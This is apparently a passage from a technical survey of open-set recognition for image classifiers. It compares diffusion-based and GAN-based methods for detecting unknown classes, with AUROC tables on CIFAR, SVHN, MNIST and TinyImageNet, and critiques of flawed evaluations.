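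If the standard deviation is 4, the denoiser can hardly distinguish the known values from each other and returns something near their average, 0. The mean error is then 0.94 for known values and 0.06 for the unknown one. Javid and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the known data lie on two parallel sheets and the unknown data lie on the plane halfway between them. The hybrids of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found would be a natural example.

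In the same example, when the value is near 0, a slight change in the noisy input can shift the denoiser's output a long way towards −1 or +1. Near a known value, with moderate noise, a slight change has much less effect. The denoiser's sensitivity to its input is therefore another possible score, and it may reveal an unknown even when the error is small.

EigenScore uses this idea to reject images for which the denoiser is very uncertain in some directions. For the best denoiser, the covariance of the clean images that could have produced a noisy image x_t is proportional to the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to x_t. EigenScore estimates the few largest eigenvalues of this covariance by slightly changing x_t and running the denoiser again, and it rejects the image if they are large.

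DUO measures sensitivity inside the network, because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. It changes the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how an intermediate layer responds, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. Then it combines this sum with the reconstruction error. To choose the layer and the weights, DUO uses rotated and flipped copies of known images in place of unknown images.

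Sensitivity cannot separate known from unknown inputs in the earlier one-pixel example, because the denoiser 0.8y has the same slope everywhere and all inputs therefore get the same sensitivity. The score is useful only when the denoiser must distinguish between several kinds of known images.

### Reconstruction and sensitivity compared

The table gives AUROCs for DUO's two signals and their combination. The reconstruction score here is the squared error at five low noise levels.

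| Known images | Unknown images | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

The first two rows are the most strongly reversed pairs. Sensitivity alone does as well as the combined score on one of them and better on the other, so reconstruction error adds nothing to the combined scores of 0.986 and 0.839. Reconstruction error helps when the known images are the simple ones, as in the third row.

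The perceptual distance probably accounts for much of the 0.979 that Graham and colleagues reported. Squared error averaged over five noise levels still gave an AUROC of 0.148 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so using several levels is not enough. Much heavier noise probably wouldn't help squared error either, because when noise hides the image completely, the best denoiser returns the average known image, and SVHN images vary less around a similar average.

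That fix doesn't work for every pair of datasets. With ImageNet as the known dataset and SVHN as the unknown one, Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.208 for Graham and colleagues' method and 0.952 for DUO.

Tests on similar datasets come closer to open-set recognition. In the next table, "Graham" is the detector that uses many noise levels. DiffPath summarises how the denoiser's output changes along a path of noise levels.

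| Known images | Unknown images | Graham | LMD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.993 | 0.899 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.995 | 0.755 | 0.855 |

The two methods based purely on reconstruction are close to chance on all four pairs. EigenScore and DUO do much better when CIFAR-10 is known and CIFAR-100 unknown, which is good evidence that a diffusion model trained on pixels holds some information about new classes. Both methods lose most of this advantage when CIFAR-100 is known and CIFAR-10 unknown. DUO's tests used 500 known and 500 unknown images, so its difference of 0.004 from EigenScore in the first row is too small to show which method is better.

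DiffPath may be detecting how images were prepared rather than their classes. It separates TinyImageNet almost perfectly from both CIFAR datasets but is near chance at telling apart the two CIFAR datasets, whose images were prepared the same way. TinyImageNet images are larger and must be shrunk first, and earlier tests showed that careless resizing can make datasets much easier to tell apart. EigenScore and DUO also do better on TinyImageNet, so the same effect may inflate their scores.

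Cost is another consideration. On the same graphics processor, LMD took 191 seconds per image and EigenScore 9.5, while DUO took 0.28.

A simpler way to look inside the network may work about as well. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) adds light noise to an image, runs the denoiser once, and records the mean and spread of the activations in one or two layers. The rejection score is how far these numbers are from their averages on known images. Across 12 pairs of datasets, AUROC averaged between 0.89 and 0.92, depending on the network and layers. The reconstruction method of Graham and colleagues averaged about 0.55 in the same tests and needed 364 runs of the network per image.

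The comparison puts reconstruction at a disadvantage, though. To treat all methods alike, Rouzoumka and colleagues used a single model trained on CIFAR-10, even when the known images were house numbers or faces. A reconstruction detector depends on a model that has learned to rebuild the known data, whereas a detector that compares activations with averages from the known dataset can work with a model trained on something else.

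### Diffusion models on pretrained features

Diffusion models can also work on an encoder's features, as in tests by Ding and colleagues. The rejection score is then a likelihood rather than a reconstruction error, although the model still learns by removing noise.

Bhuyan's *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares three encoders in this role, with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and ResNet-50 is an older classification network. The last column uses CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. The AUROCs are for standardised features.

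| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

In these results, the choice of encoder determines whether the detector responds mainly to new kinds of objects or to low-level changes. DINOv2 separates the new classes of CIFAR-100 well but barely responds to corruption. ResNet-50 does the reverse, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 drops to 0.697 without standardisation.

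DINOv2's score of 0.568, which Bhuyan treats as a blind spot, is mostly an advantage for open-set recognition, unless the corruption also stops the classifier from recognising the image.

Developers can partly predict these strengths from known images alone. One predictor is the drop in average log-likelihood when they blur known images and add noise. The drop was 4,171 for ResNet-50, 282 for CLIP and 81 for DINOv2, and the encoders rank in the same order by AUROC on corrupted images. Another predictor is the share of variation in likelihood that class labels explain. Across two versions of each encoder, this share had a rank correlation of 0.77 with AUROC on CIFAR-100. But the sample is only six detectors built from three encoders, and the artificial blur and noise resemble the corruptions in the test.

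Bhuyan's system combines the encoders by computing, for each one, the share of held-out known images that have a lower likelihood than the test image. It uses the smallest share to decide whether to reject the image, so a very low share from one encoder is enough for rejection.

The next table compares this combination with methods that work on pixels. CIFAR-10 is the known dataset, and the figures for DUO come from the DUO paper.

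| Method | Works on | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | Pixels | 0.607 | 0.992 |
| Projection Regret | Pixels | 0.775 | 0.993 |
| EigenScore | Pixels | 0.880 | 0.810 |
| DUO | Pixels | 0.876 | 0.986 |
| Three encoders combined | Features | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | Features | 0.976 | 0.978 |

With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, LMD and Projection Regret detect SVHN almost perfectly, though Javid and colleagues list only 0.821 for LMD. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level statistics. Both methods do far worse on CIFAR-100, where mainly the classes change. Projection Regret's lead over LMD there is consistent with its aim of cancelling the background. But with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unknown one, Projection Regret scores 0.577 and LMD 0.568, so the cancellation doesn't always help.

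The encoder matters more than the density model, as Ding and colleagues also found. Nearest-neighbour distances alone score 0.976 with DINOv2 and 0.775 with ResNet-50. On new classes, the diffusion model scores higher with DINOv2 features alone (0.963) than with combined encoders.

The classifier that an open-set system needs anyway is also competitive with the pixel-based methods. In the same comparison, a softmax threshold on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 0.885 on CIFAR-100, slightly above EigenScore and DUO.

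### Encoders that have already seen the unknown classes

Bhuyan's list of the method's limitations omits a problem with the high scores for pretrained features. CLIP and DINOv2 were each trained on well over a hundred million images, which almost certainly included most of the CIFAR-100 classes that the detector is meant to reject as unknown, such as tulips, bicycles and beavers. The diffusion models behind LMD and Projection Regret, by contrast, were trained only on CIFAR-10.

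Training an encoder on unlabeled images of a class can still help a detector reject that class as unknown. If DINOv2 was trained on many photographs of tulips, it may give them similar features, far from those of cats, trucks and the other CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector fitted to CIFAR-10 can reject them. An encoder trained without any flowers might have no features for petals and could place a tulip near a known class.

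Exposure alone doesn't guarantee success. ResNet-50 is usually trained on ImageNet, which also contains many of the objects in CIFAR-100, yet its features performed much worse than DINOv2's. The method and scale of training evidently matter too. The same concern applies less strongly to LPIPS, because the AlexNet it uses was trained on ImageNet. Detectors that use LPIPS are therefore not trained only on known images, even when their diffusion model is.

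How serious this is depends on the application. A system that sorts holiday photographs will mostly encounter unknowns that a large encoder has already seen, so the benefit is real. For a newly discovered species or a new kind of factory defect, the AUROC of 0.976 is weak evidence of how well the method will work. A fairer test would use an encoder trained on a collection that contains no images of the unknown classes. Such a collection is difficult to produce at web scale because most of the images have no reliable class labels to search by.

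## GAN-made unknowns: class mixtures and counterfactual images

Hybrids of known classes weaken detectors based on reconstruction error, but they can also serve as training examples of unknowns. A hybrid of a 0 and a 1, for example, belongs to no known class. G-OpenMax and counterfactual image generation both make such images with a GAN trained on the K known classes, then train a new classifier with K + 1 outputs to label them "unknown".

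### Mixing class labels

G-OpenMax, the method of Ge and colleagues, uses a conditional GAN. During training, the generator receives random noise and a label vector, which has a 1 for the desired class and a 0 for every other class. After training, G-OpenMax gives it label vectors that stand for no single class. It draws the first K − 1 entries at random, for instance from a normal distribution, and chooses the last so that all K add up to one:

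m_K = 1 − (m_1 + … + m_{K−1}).

If the known classes are the digits 0, 1 and 4, draws of 0.7 and −0.2 give the vector (0.7, −0.2, 0.5), which combines 0 with 4 and subtracts a little of 1. "Mixture" is a slightly loose term because entries can be negative.

Ge and colleagues mix labels in a conditional GAN instead of mixing pixels, because averaging photographs of two birds doesn't produce a photograph of a third kind of bird. The GAN takes the label as a separate input from the noise, so the class can change while the rest of the image stays plausible.

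Some mixtures still look like known classes, so G-OpenMax filters them with a classifier trained on the known classes. G-OpenMax treats the class with the largest entry in the vector as the correct label, which is 0 in the example. It discards the image if the classifier predicts 0 and otherwise uses it as an example of "unknown".

This filter can wrongly keep an image or wrongly discard one. If the generator turns (0.7, −0.2, 0.5) into a clean 4, the classifier correctly labels it a 4. That disagrees with the assumed label, so G-OpenMax adds an ordinary 4 to the unknown class. If the generator instead produces a strange hybrid that the classifier labels a 0, G-OpenMax discards it, although an unknown that the classifier mistakes for a known digit would be especially useful in training.

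G-OpenMax then trains a second network on the real and synthetic images together and applies OpenMax to all K + 1 of its outputs. This network computes a score for "unknown" directly, whereas the original OpenMax builds that score only from the amounts it subtracts from the known classes' scores.

### Characters and photographs

Ge and colleagues assume that unknown classes lie in the same subspace as the known ones, meaning that they share the properties the generator has learned to combine. They explicitly exclude test objects from other datasets. The assumption suits handwriting, where new characters reuse familiar strokes. A generator trained only on the digits 2 to 7 produced some synthetic unknowns that resembled 8s and 9s, apparently as variants of 3 and 4.

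The first experiment used six known and four unknown MNIST digits. The second used HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols, with 60 known and 35 unknown classes. A single GAN had trouble converging when trained on all 60 known classes, so Ge and colleagues trained several, each on 20 randomly chosen classes.

On MNIST, the F-measure of an ordinary softmax threshold fell quickly as unknown classes were added to the test. The same threshold on a network trained with synthetic unknowns did about as well as OpenMax at about 13% openness, so the synthetic images were useful even without OpenMax. G-OpenMax, which combines OpenMax with synthetic unknowns, improved on OpenMax on both datasets. Its accuracy on unknown images was nearly 10 percentage points higher than OpenMax's when each method used its best threshold.

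That last figure somewhat overstates the method's performance. A system that rejects everything has perfect accuracy on unknowns, and Ge and colleagues appear to have chosen the size of the Weibull tail using results on the unknown test images. The F-measure is better evidence because it also counts errors on known classes.

They had expected a larger gain on HASYv2, whose many classes should give more varied mixtures. But the mixtures were poorer. Some were hard for a person to understand, and others had random dots in the background.

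Ge and colleagues found that the method brought no obvious improvement over OpenMax on ImageNet photographs. Some mixtures had unrealistic colours and overall structure, while others collapsed into a single class. They suggest that ImageNet's classes vary too much to share many features in the latent space, so mixing labels achieves little more than mixing pixels. If a collapsed mixture of "husky" and "teapot" looks like an ordinary husky and passes the filter, the classifier also learns to reject huskies.

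A better GAN would fix the image quality but would still be limited by its labels. Jang (2021), in *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns*, points out that a conditional GAN can produce only images that follow from combinations of known labels. If the known classes are 0 and 1, neither has the bar of a 7, so mixing their labels should not lead the generator to draw one.

### Moving an image out of its class

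Neal and colleagues start from a real image, called the seed, and look for the smallest change that takes it outside every known class. They borrow the term "counterfactual" from the philosopher David Lewis. His example is the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", which he takes to be about a situation as similar to ours as the missing tails permit. A counterfactual image is likewise as similar to its seed as leaving the known classes permits. (The method that regenerates a test image under each known label uses the same word, but its images are supposed to belong to known classes.)

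The search needs an encoder E, a generator G and a critic D, which scores how realistic an image is. The critic does the job of a GAN's discriminator but outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. Its training raises the scores of real images relative to those of rebuilt ones, with a penalty that keeps the score from changing too steeply between similar images. The encoder and generator minimise

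L_G = Σ_x [‖x − G(E(x))‖₁ − D(G(E(x)))].

The first term is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the second rewards rebuilt images that the critic scores as realistic. Because the generator must rebuild every training image, it is less likely to produce only a few kinds of image, a common failure of GANs. The encoder also provides the starting code for the search.

### The counterfactual objective

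Neal and colleagues also train an ordinary classifier C_K on the known classes. For a seed image x, they choose the code z that minimises

‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ_i exp C_K(G(z))_i),

where C_K(G(z))_i is the classifier's logit for class i when it receives the decoded image.

The first term is the squared distance from the seed's code, so it keeps the new image similar to the seed image. The second term is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of "unknown", whose logit is fixed at 0. Since exp(0) = 1, this probability is 1/(1 + Σ_i exp v_i) for known logits v_i. The second term approaches zero when every known logit is very low.

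With three known classes, a seed image with the logits (5, 0, 0) has a second term of log(1 + 148.4 + 1 + 1) = 5.0, and the probability of "unknown" is less than 1%. For an image with the logits (−3, −3, −3), the second term is log(1 + 3 × 0.05) = 0.14, and the probability of "unknown" is 87%. If the squared distance between the two images' codes is 1.5, moving from the seed to the second image lowers the total from 5.0 to 1.64. If the squared distance is 6, the total rises to 6.14, so a smaller change would give a lower total.

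The objective favours images that resemble no class over hybrids that strongly resemble several. For example, logits of (5, 5, 5) give each class a probability of one third, the lowest possible softmax confidence, but the second term is then 6.1, higher than for the seed.

Gradient descent changes the code for a fixed number of steps. Neal and colleagues published a small MNIST example that takes 100 steps with a step size of 0.01. Each code is a vector of 20 numbers with length one. The distance term is the squared distance between two codes averaged over the 20 numbers, so it is at most 4/20 = 0.2. This is small compared with the second term, which starts near 5, so the distance term is a weak restraint. In this example, the limited number of small steps probably does more to keep an image near its seed.

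The search changes the code instead of the pixels to avoid adversarial examples, which are images with pixel changes, often too small to notice, that alter a classifier's answer. A 5 changed this way still looks like a 5, so it would be a bad example of "unknown". A search through codes can reach only images the generator can produce, which are more likely to show a visible change of shape.

### Retraining and scoring

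Neal and colleagues generate 6,400 counterfactual images for each dataset. That is about two synthetic images for every three real ones in TinyImageNet, which has 20 known classes with 500 training images each, and about one for every ten in SVHN.

The new classifier starts with the weights of C_K. Adding a constant zero to the K logits already makes it a classifier with K + 1 classes, so it needs no new output weights. It then trains on the real images with their own labels and the synthetic ones labelled "unknown". At test time there is no OpenMax step, and the rejection score is

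P* = P(unknown | x) − max_i P(i | x), where i runs over the known classes.

Suppose two images both have a probability of 0.3 for "unknown". One has 0.7 for the digit 4, so its score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The other has 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2 for three digits, so its score is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. The second image is more suspicious because it fits no digit well, but P(unknown) alone would not distinguish the two images.

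P* subtracts the same kind of signal that a softmax threshold uses, so the score combines an old method with the new output. Neal and colleagues don't report how well P(unknown) works alone.

### What the synthetic images gained

The table gives AUROCs from the 2018 experiments, with the standard deviation over five random splits where the paper reports it.

| Setting | Softmax threshold | G-OpenMax, re-implemented | Counterfactual images |
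|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 ± 0.006 | 0.984 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.004 |
| SVHN | 0.886 ± 0.014 | 0.896 ± 0.017 | 0.910 ± 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 ± 0.038 | 0.675 ± 0.044 | 0.699 ± 0.038 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.819 | 0.827 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.580 | 0.586 |

Counterfactual images had the highest average in every setting, but the evidence is much stronger for digits than for photographs. If we treat the five splits for each method as independent samples, the gains over softmax on MNIST and SVHN are about three times their standard error. On CIFAR-10, the gain of 0.022 is slightly smaller than its standard error, and OpenMax, which uses no synthetic images, came within 0.004 of the counterfactual method. On TinyImageNet, the gain is 0.009, with no standard deviation reported. Much of the variation comes from which classes are known, so comparing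 the methods split by split might give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only averages.

Closed-set accuracy rose slightly, from 80.1% to 82.1% on CIFAR-10, from 94.7% to 95.1% on SVHN and from 99.5% to 99.6% on MNIST. The gains may be noise, or they may come from longer training, since the new classifier starts from the old one's weights. The paper mentions no ordinary classifier that had the same additional training. Such a classifier might also have rejected unknowns a little better.

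The G-OpenMax column tests a variant that Neal and colleagues built themselves, because the original's conditional GAN was out of date. It uses their own encoder and generator and blends the codes of two training images:

x_mix = G(θE(x₁) + (1 − θ)E(x₂)), with θ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

This version of G-OpenMax keeps a blend as "unknown" if no known class has a probability of 0.5 or more. That rules out any image the classifier divides between only two classes, because one of them must have at least 0.5. The original G-OpenMax combines many labels instead of two images and keeps the images that the classifier misclassifies. The column's results are therefore weak evidence of how the original would have performed.

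Comparing the class blends with the counterfactual images helps to judge the counterfactual search, since both methods used the same kind of generator and the same number of synthetic images. On CIFAR-10 the blends did slightly worse than the softmax threshold. Neal and colleagues suggest that blending digits often gives something close to a real character, while blending large deformable objects such as animals is less likely to give a realistic new class. However, the blending method scores test images with OpenMax and the counterfactual method uses P*, so some of the difference between their results may come from the scores.

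### Low confidence as a stand-in for "unknown"

The counterfactual method labels an image "unknown" because the classifier C_K gives it low logits. Neal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no perfect test of whether an image lies outside the known classes, so they use the classifier as an approximation. But a classifier can give low logits to an image of a known class and high logits to an image of an unknown one.

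A badly written or faint 4 may get low logits although it is still a 4. If the search lowers the logits by smudging a 4, the smudged image is used in training as an "unknown", and the new classifier learns to reject difficult 4s. This problem would not show up in closed-set accuracy, but it would lower AUROC. The gains on MNIST and SVHN therefore suggest that such examples did not dominate on those datasets.

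The overall level of the logits can also be misleading, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and ordinary training doesn't determine their level. Subtracting 8 from each of the logits (5, 0, 0) gives (−3, −8, −8). The classifier is still 99% confident in the first class, but the second term of the objective drops from 5.0 to 0.05, which is lower than for (−3, −3, −3). So an image could satisfy the objective while the classifier remained confident in one class. Training C_K with the constant zero logit would reduce the problem, because known images would then need a logit well above zero, but the published MNIST example trains C_K with an ordinary softmax.

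The most dangerous unknowns are those the classifier confidently accepts, such as a 7 that it reads as a 1. These have high logits, and the search moves away from high logits, so the synthetic set will contain few of them. In *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition*, Moon, Park and colleagues (2022) found that GAN images were only moderately difficult for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Most fell near the boundaries between classes, and only some fell inside a class.

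To make harder examples, Moon and colleagues train a second network, the Copycat, to imitate the classifier's internal features on real images without matching them exactly. These imperfect features are fed into the classifier partway through its layers, and it usually assigns them to a known class. Labelling them "unknown" would conflict with the ordinary training, so the training target is half the true label and half an even spread over all the classes. With six known classes, this gives 0.58 to the true class and 0.08 to each of the others. The classifier learns to be less confident about features that only approximate real ones. This method no longer relies on low confidence to find examples, but it also no longer labels them as unknown.

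Generating unknowns without relying on low classifier confidence is hard. Jang criticises counterfactual image generation for missing unknowns that lie far from the known classes but still fool the classifier. His own GAN makes images for ten different synthetic unknown classes, which keeps them varied. But the system learns from a generated image only if an ordinary classifier is less confident about it than about 99% of the training images, which excludes the images that fool the classifier.

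The counterfactual objective also represents novelty only as a loss of familiar features, as Rabinowitz and colleagues say open-set methods do in general. Its classifier term falls when a known class becomes less recognisable, so the search may break the circle of a 0. But nothing in the objective rewards adding a feature that no known class has, such as a new stroke.

The classifier could also take a shortcut based on low-level image statistics, because every known image in the new training set is real and every unknown image comes from the generator. If the generator leaves a slight blur or a regular pattern, the classifier can recognise "unknown" by that trace without learning anything about objects. One could test for this by also passing known images through the encoder and generator while keeping their class labels, but the paper reports no such control. The traces can't explain the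 gains on MNIST and SVHN, because the unknown digits in the tests are real images. The classifier may have relied on the shortcut more on photographs, where the gains are smaller and realistic images are harder to generate.

### Can nearby examples protect against distant unknowns?

Counterfactual images lie close to the known classes, while real unknowns can be anywhere. Neal and colleagues compare their approach to a support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on the training points closest to it. If the analogy holds, a classifier trained with a layer of examples just outside the known classes will also reject unknowns farther away.

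In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) found some support for this idea with two known classes in the plane. They train a classifier with no "unknown" output to give every known class the same probability on outliers. With 100 outliers spread over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident around the known data. When the 100 outliers came from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only near the known data, even when tested over the whole larger square. They suggest that the effect of training near the boundary might spread outwards.

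A mathematical result gives reason to doubt this. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% in almost any direction away from the data. Far enough out, the network acts as a linear map, so the logit with the steepest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin. The theorem needs only the mild condition that no two logits have identical slopes.

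An extra output for "unknown" helps if it has the highest score. Suppose that, beyond some point in one direction, the logit for the digit 1 is 0.1α − 2, where α is the distance from the data. The other known logits are very low, and "unknown" has a constant logit of 0. At α = 10, where the synthetic examples lie, the logit for 1 is −1, and "unknown" has a probability of 0.73. At α = 50, the logit for 1 is 3, and the classifier labels the input a 1 with a probability of 0.95. If the slope were −0.1, the classifier would reject everything further out. Training on examples at α = 10 lowers the logit at that distance but doesn't directly control its slope.

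*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) compared the design of Lee and colleagues with a classifier that has an explicit "unknown" output, using two-dimensional data. The known classes were two round clusters, the training outliers lay just outside them, and the test points filled a square 100 units wide. Lee and colleagues' design gave high confidence to many distant points, which the classifier with the "unknown" output rejected. When the training outliers covered the whole square, both designs worked. This may explain why Lee and colleagues reported a better result, since their outliers were spread through a wide area around the clusters instead of forming a thin layer.

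The result supports Neal and colleagues' use of K + 1 outputs, but Vernekar and colleagues can't guarantee that training always produces the right slopes. The result also depends on having examples all around the known data. When they trained the GAN that Lee and colleagues had designed to make such outliers, its outliers left parts of the boundary uncovered, even in two dimensions. Lee and colleagues had shown better coverage, but with a classifier already trained on suitable outliers.

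The network's design can also provide the guarantee. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) add an extra logit designed to exceed the logits of all known classes far from the training data. This provably prevents extreme confidence there, whatever examples the network was trained on.

The theorem applies less directly to images, since pixel values have a limited range and no image is infinitely far away. But images have far more than two dimensions, which makes coverage harder. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, quantifies this for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. If a decoder generates digits from codes of eight numbers, its outputs form an eight-dimensional surface, and 776 independent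 directions lead off it at each point. Counterfactual images are also decoder outputs, so none of them lie off the surface in those directions.

The follow-up therefore generates two kinds of outlier. Decoding codes at the edge of each class changes the object, while pushing real images off the surface in random directions mostly changes the background. A few examples were enough in practice. A classifier with an "unknown" output, trained on the digits 0 to 4 and these outliers, had the following AUROCs. The last column is for ODIN, the refined softmax threshold.

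| Unknown images | With synthetic outliers | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clothing | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Printed letters | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.991 | 0.923 |
| Digits 5 to 9 | 0.938 | 0.934 |

Nearby examples worked well for rejecting distant unknowns here, although Vernekar and colleagues used the printed letters to tune the method. The new digits were the hardest to reject because they are the most similar to the known ones. The synthetic outliers had almost no advantage over ODIN on these digits. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known digits, the classifier trained with them wrongly accepted 23% of the new ones, compared with 20% for ODIN.

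Coverage is a bigger problem with photographs. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as its only outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, this raised the share of house numbers rejected from 14% to nearly 100%, but lowered the share from 14% to 10% for TinyImageNet images and from 14% to 11% for LSUN scenes. A classifier trained to recognize house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, rejected nearly all unknown images of every kind tested. Varied photographs evidently cover more of the space of unknowns than house numbers do.

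When Lee and colleagues used their GAN in place of real outliers, the share of LSUN scenes rejected by the CIFAR-10 classifier rose to 39%. Examples made only from known images can therefore give some protection against photographs from other datasets, though the classifier still accepted most of the scenes as known. Lee and colleagues also tuned the training with 1,000 images from each unknown dataset, an advantage that a deployed system would not have.

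Counterfactual images helped less in similar CIFAR-10 tests that Yoshihashi and colleagues ran for CROSR. The counterfactual method did slightly better than a softmax threshold on the two LSUN sets and slightly worse on the two ImageNet sets. Its average F1 was 0.642, against 0.645 for softmax, although a different rejection threshold might have favoured it.

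## Later generators: OpenGAN and diffusion-made outliers

Class mixtures and counterfactual images come from GANs trained only on the known classes. Later methods use information from outside those classes. OpenGAN uses some real outliers, and diffusion methods use image generators trained on billions of captioned web pictures. Their published scores are higher, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the synthetic examples.

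### The discriminator as the detector

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) keeps the GAN's discriminator and uses it to decide whether an input belongs to the known classes, instead of training a separate classifier on generated images. (An image generator from 2020 has the same name.) The real images used to train an ordinary GAN all show known classes, so a low D(x), the estimated probability that an input is real, could indicate an unknown class. Earlier attempts to use a discriminator this way had worked badly.

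One reason is the state that GAN training aims for. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_known(x) / (p_known(x) + p_G(x)),

where p_known and p_G are the densities of known and generated images. Suppose that early in training the generator draws crude digits, some of which look like 7s. At an ordinary 4, let p_known be 0.8 and p_G be 0.2, so D is 0.8. At a 7, let them be 0.01 and 0.09, so D is 0.1 and the detector rejects the 7. If the generator later matches the known digits perfectly, the two densities are equal everywhere and D is 0.5 for both images. Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0, and training doesn't determine D at all.

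Real GANs rarely reach this state, but Kong and Ramanan found that the best detectors were checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from the middle of training. Neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the lowest training error worked well. A checkpoint's accuracy at separating real images from generated ones did not predict its accuracy at separating known classes from unknown ones. They therefore chose the checkpoint that best separated known images from a validation set of real outliers.

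OpenGAN usually works on features instead of pixels. The generator produces feature vectors like those that a classifier trained on the known classes computes just before its logits. Real outliers can also take part in the training, in which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers

E_known[log D(x)] + λ_o E_outlier[log(1 − D(x))] + λ_G E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

With λ_o = 0 this is an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0. It uses real outliers only to choose the checkpoint. With a positive λ_o, the best discriminator D has an extra term, λ_o p_outlier(x), in its denominator. D then stays near zero for inputs that resemble the outliers, even if the generator matches the known data perfectly.

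### Unknown classes that choose their own detector

The table gives AUROCs on the common benchmark, with nearest-neighbour distances as a simple baseline.

| Setting | Nearest neighbours, features | OpenGAN-0, pixels | OpenGAN-0, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.692 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

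Kong and Ramanan tuned the models on the same validation sets they used to measure AUROC, so these scores don't measure performance on unknown classes in the usual sense. The four "unknown" digits helped to choose the checkpoint that was then tested on rejecting them. They themselves call it unrealistic to select a model on test data, and name C2AE as an example. If they are right, that could partly explain C2AE's high original figures.

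Some of the discriminators must have learned something useful, because selection can't produce a good detector if none of the checkpoints is one. But the scores come from the checkpoint that works best on these particular unknowns, and a developer without examples of them couldn't tell which checkpoint that is.

A side experiment compares pixels and features within one kind of model, a comparison that Huang and colleagues did not make for CSSR. The model is a BiGAN, a GAN with an added encoder, so it provides both a reconstruction error and a discriminator. The AUROC of the reconstruction error rose from 0.822 on pixels to 0.976 on features for SVHN, and from 0.924 to 0.967 for CIFAR-10. The discriminator on features reached 0.993 for SVHN and 0.973 for CIFAR-10, so with features, the choice between reconstruction and discrimination made little difference. These models, too, were selected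 using the unknown classes.

### Outliers from a different dataset

A fairer design takes the outliers for training or selection from one dataset and the test unknowns from another. Kong and Ramanan used the 200 classes of TinyImageNet as known and drew outliers from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes (street scenes). They compared OpenGAN with a binary classifier trained to separate known images from real outliers, without generated ones. The AUROCs below are averages over the 12 pairs in which the two outlier datasets differ.

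| Detector | Use of real outliers | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | Training | 0.512 | 0.893 |
| OpenGAN-0 | Choosing a checkpoint | 0.944 | 0.980 |
| OpenGAN | Training | 0.959 | 0.980 |

The binary classifier on pixels recognises the outliers it was trained on but few others. When trained with MNIST as the outliers, for example, it scored 0.113 on Cityscapes. Training on generated examples largely fixes this. When OpenGAN works on features instead of pixels, it does equally well whether the real outliers are used for training or only to choose the checkpoint.

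This design keeps the test classes out of training and selection, but it may not measure how well a detector recognizes new classes. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet share some classes, such as dogs, so a detector that separates the two datasets almost perfectly must be rejecting some images for reasons other than their class. Kong and Ramanan also enlarged the MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images to 64 pixels by interpolation, which blurs them. Using blurred images as the outlier set could lead to selecting a checkpoint that detects blur, and that checkpoint would do well on the other blurred sets.

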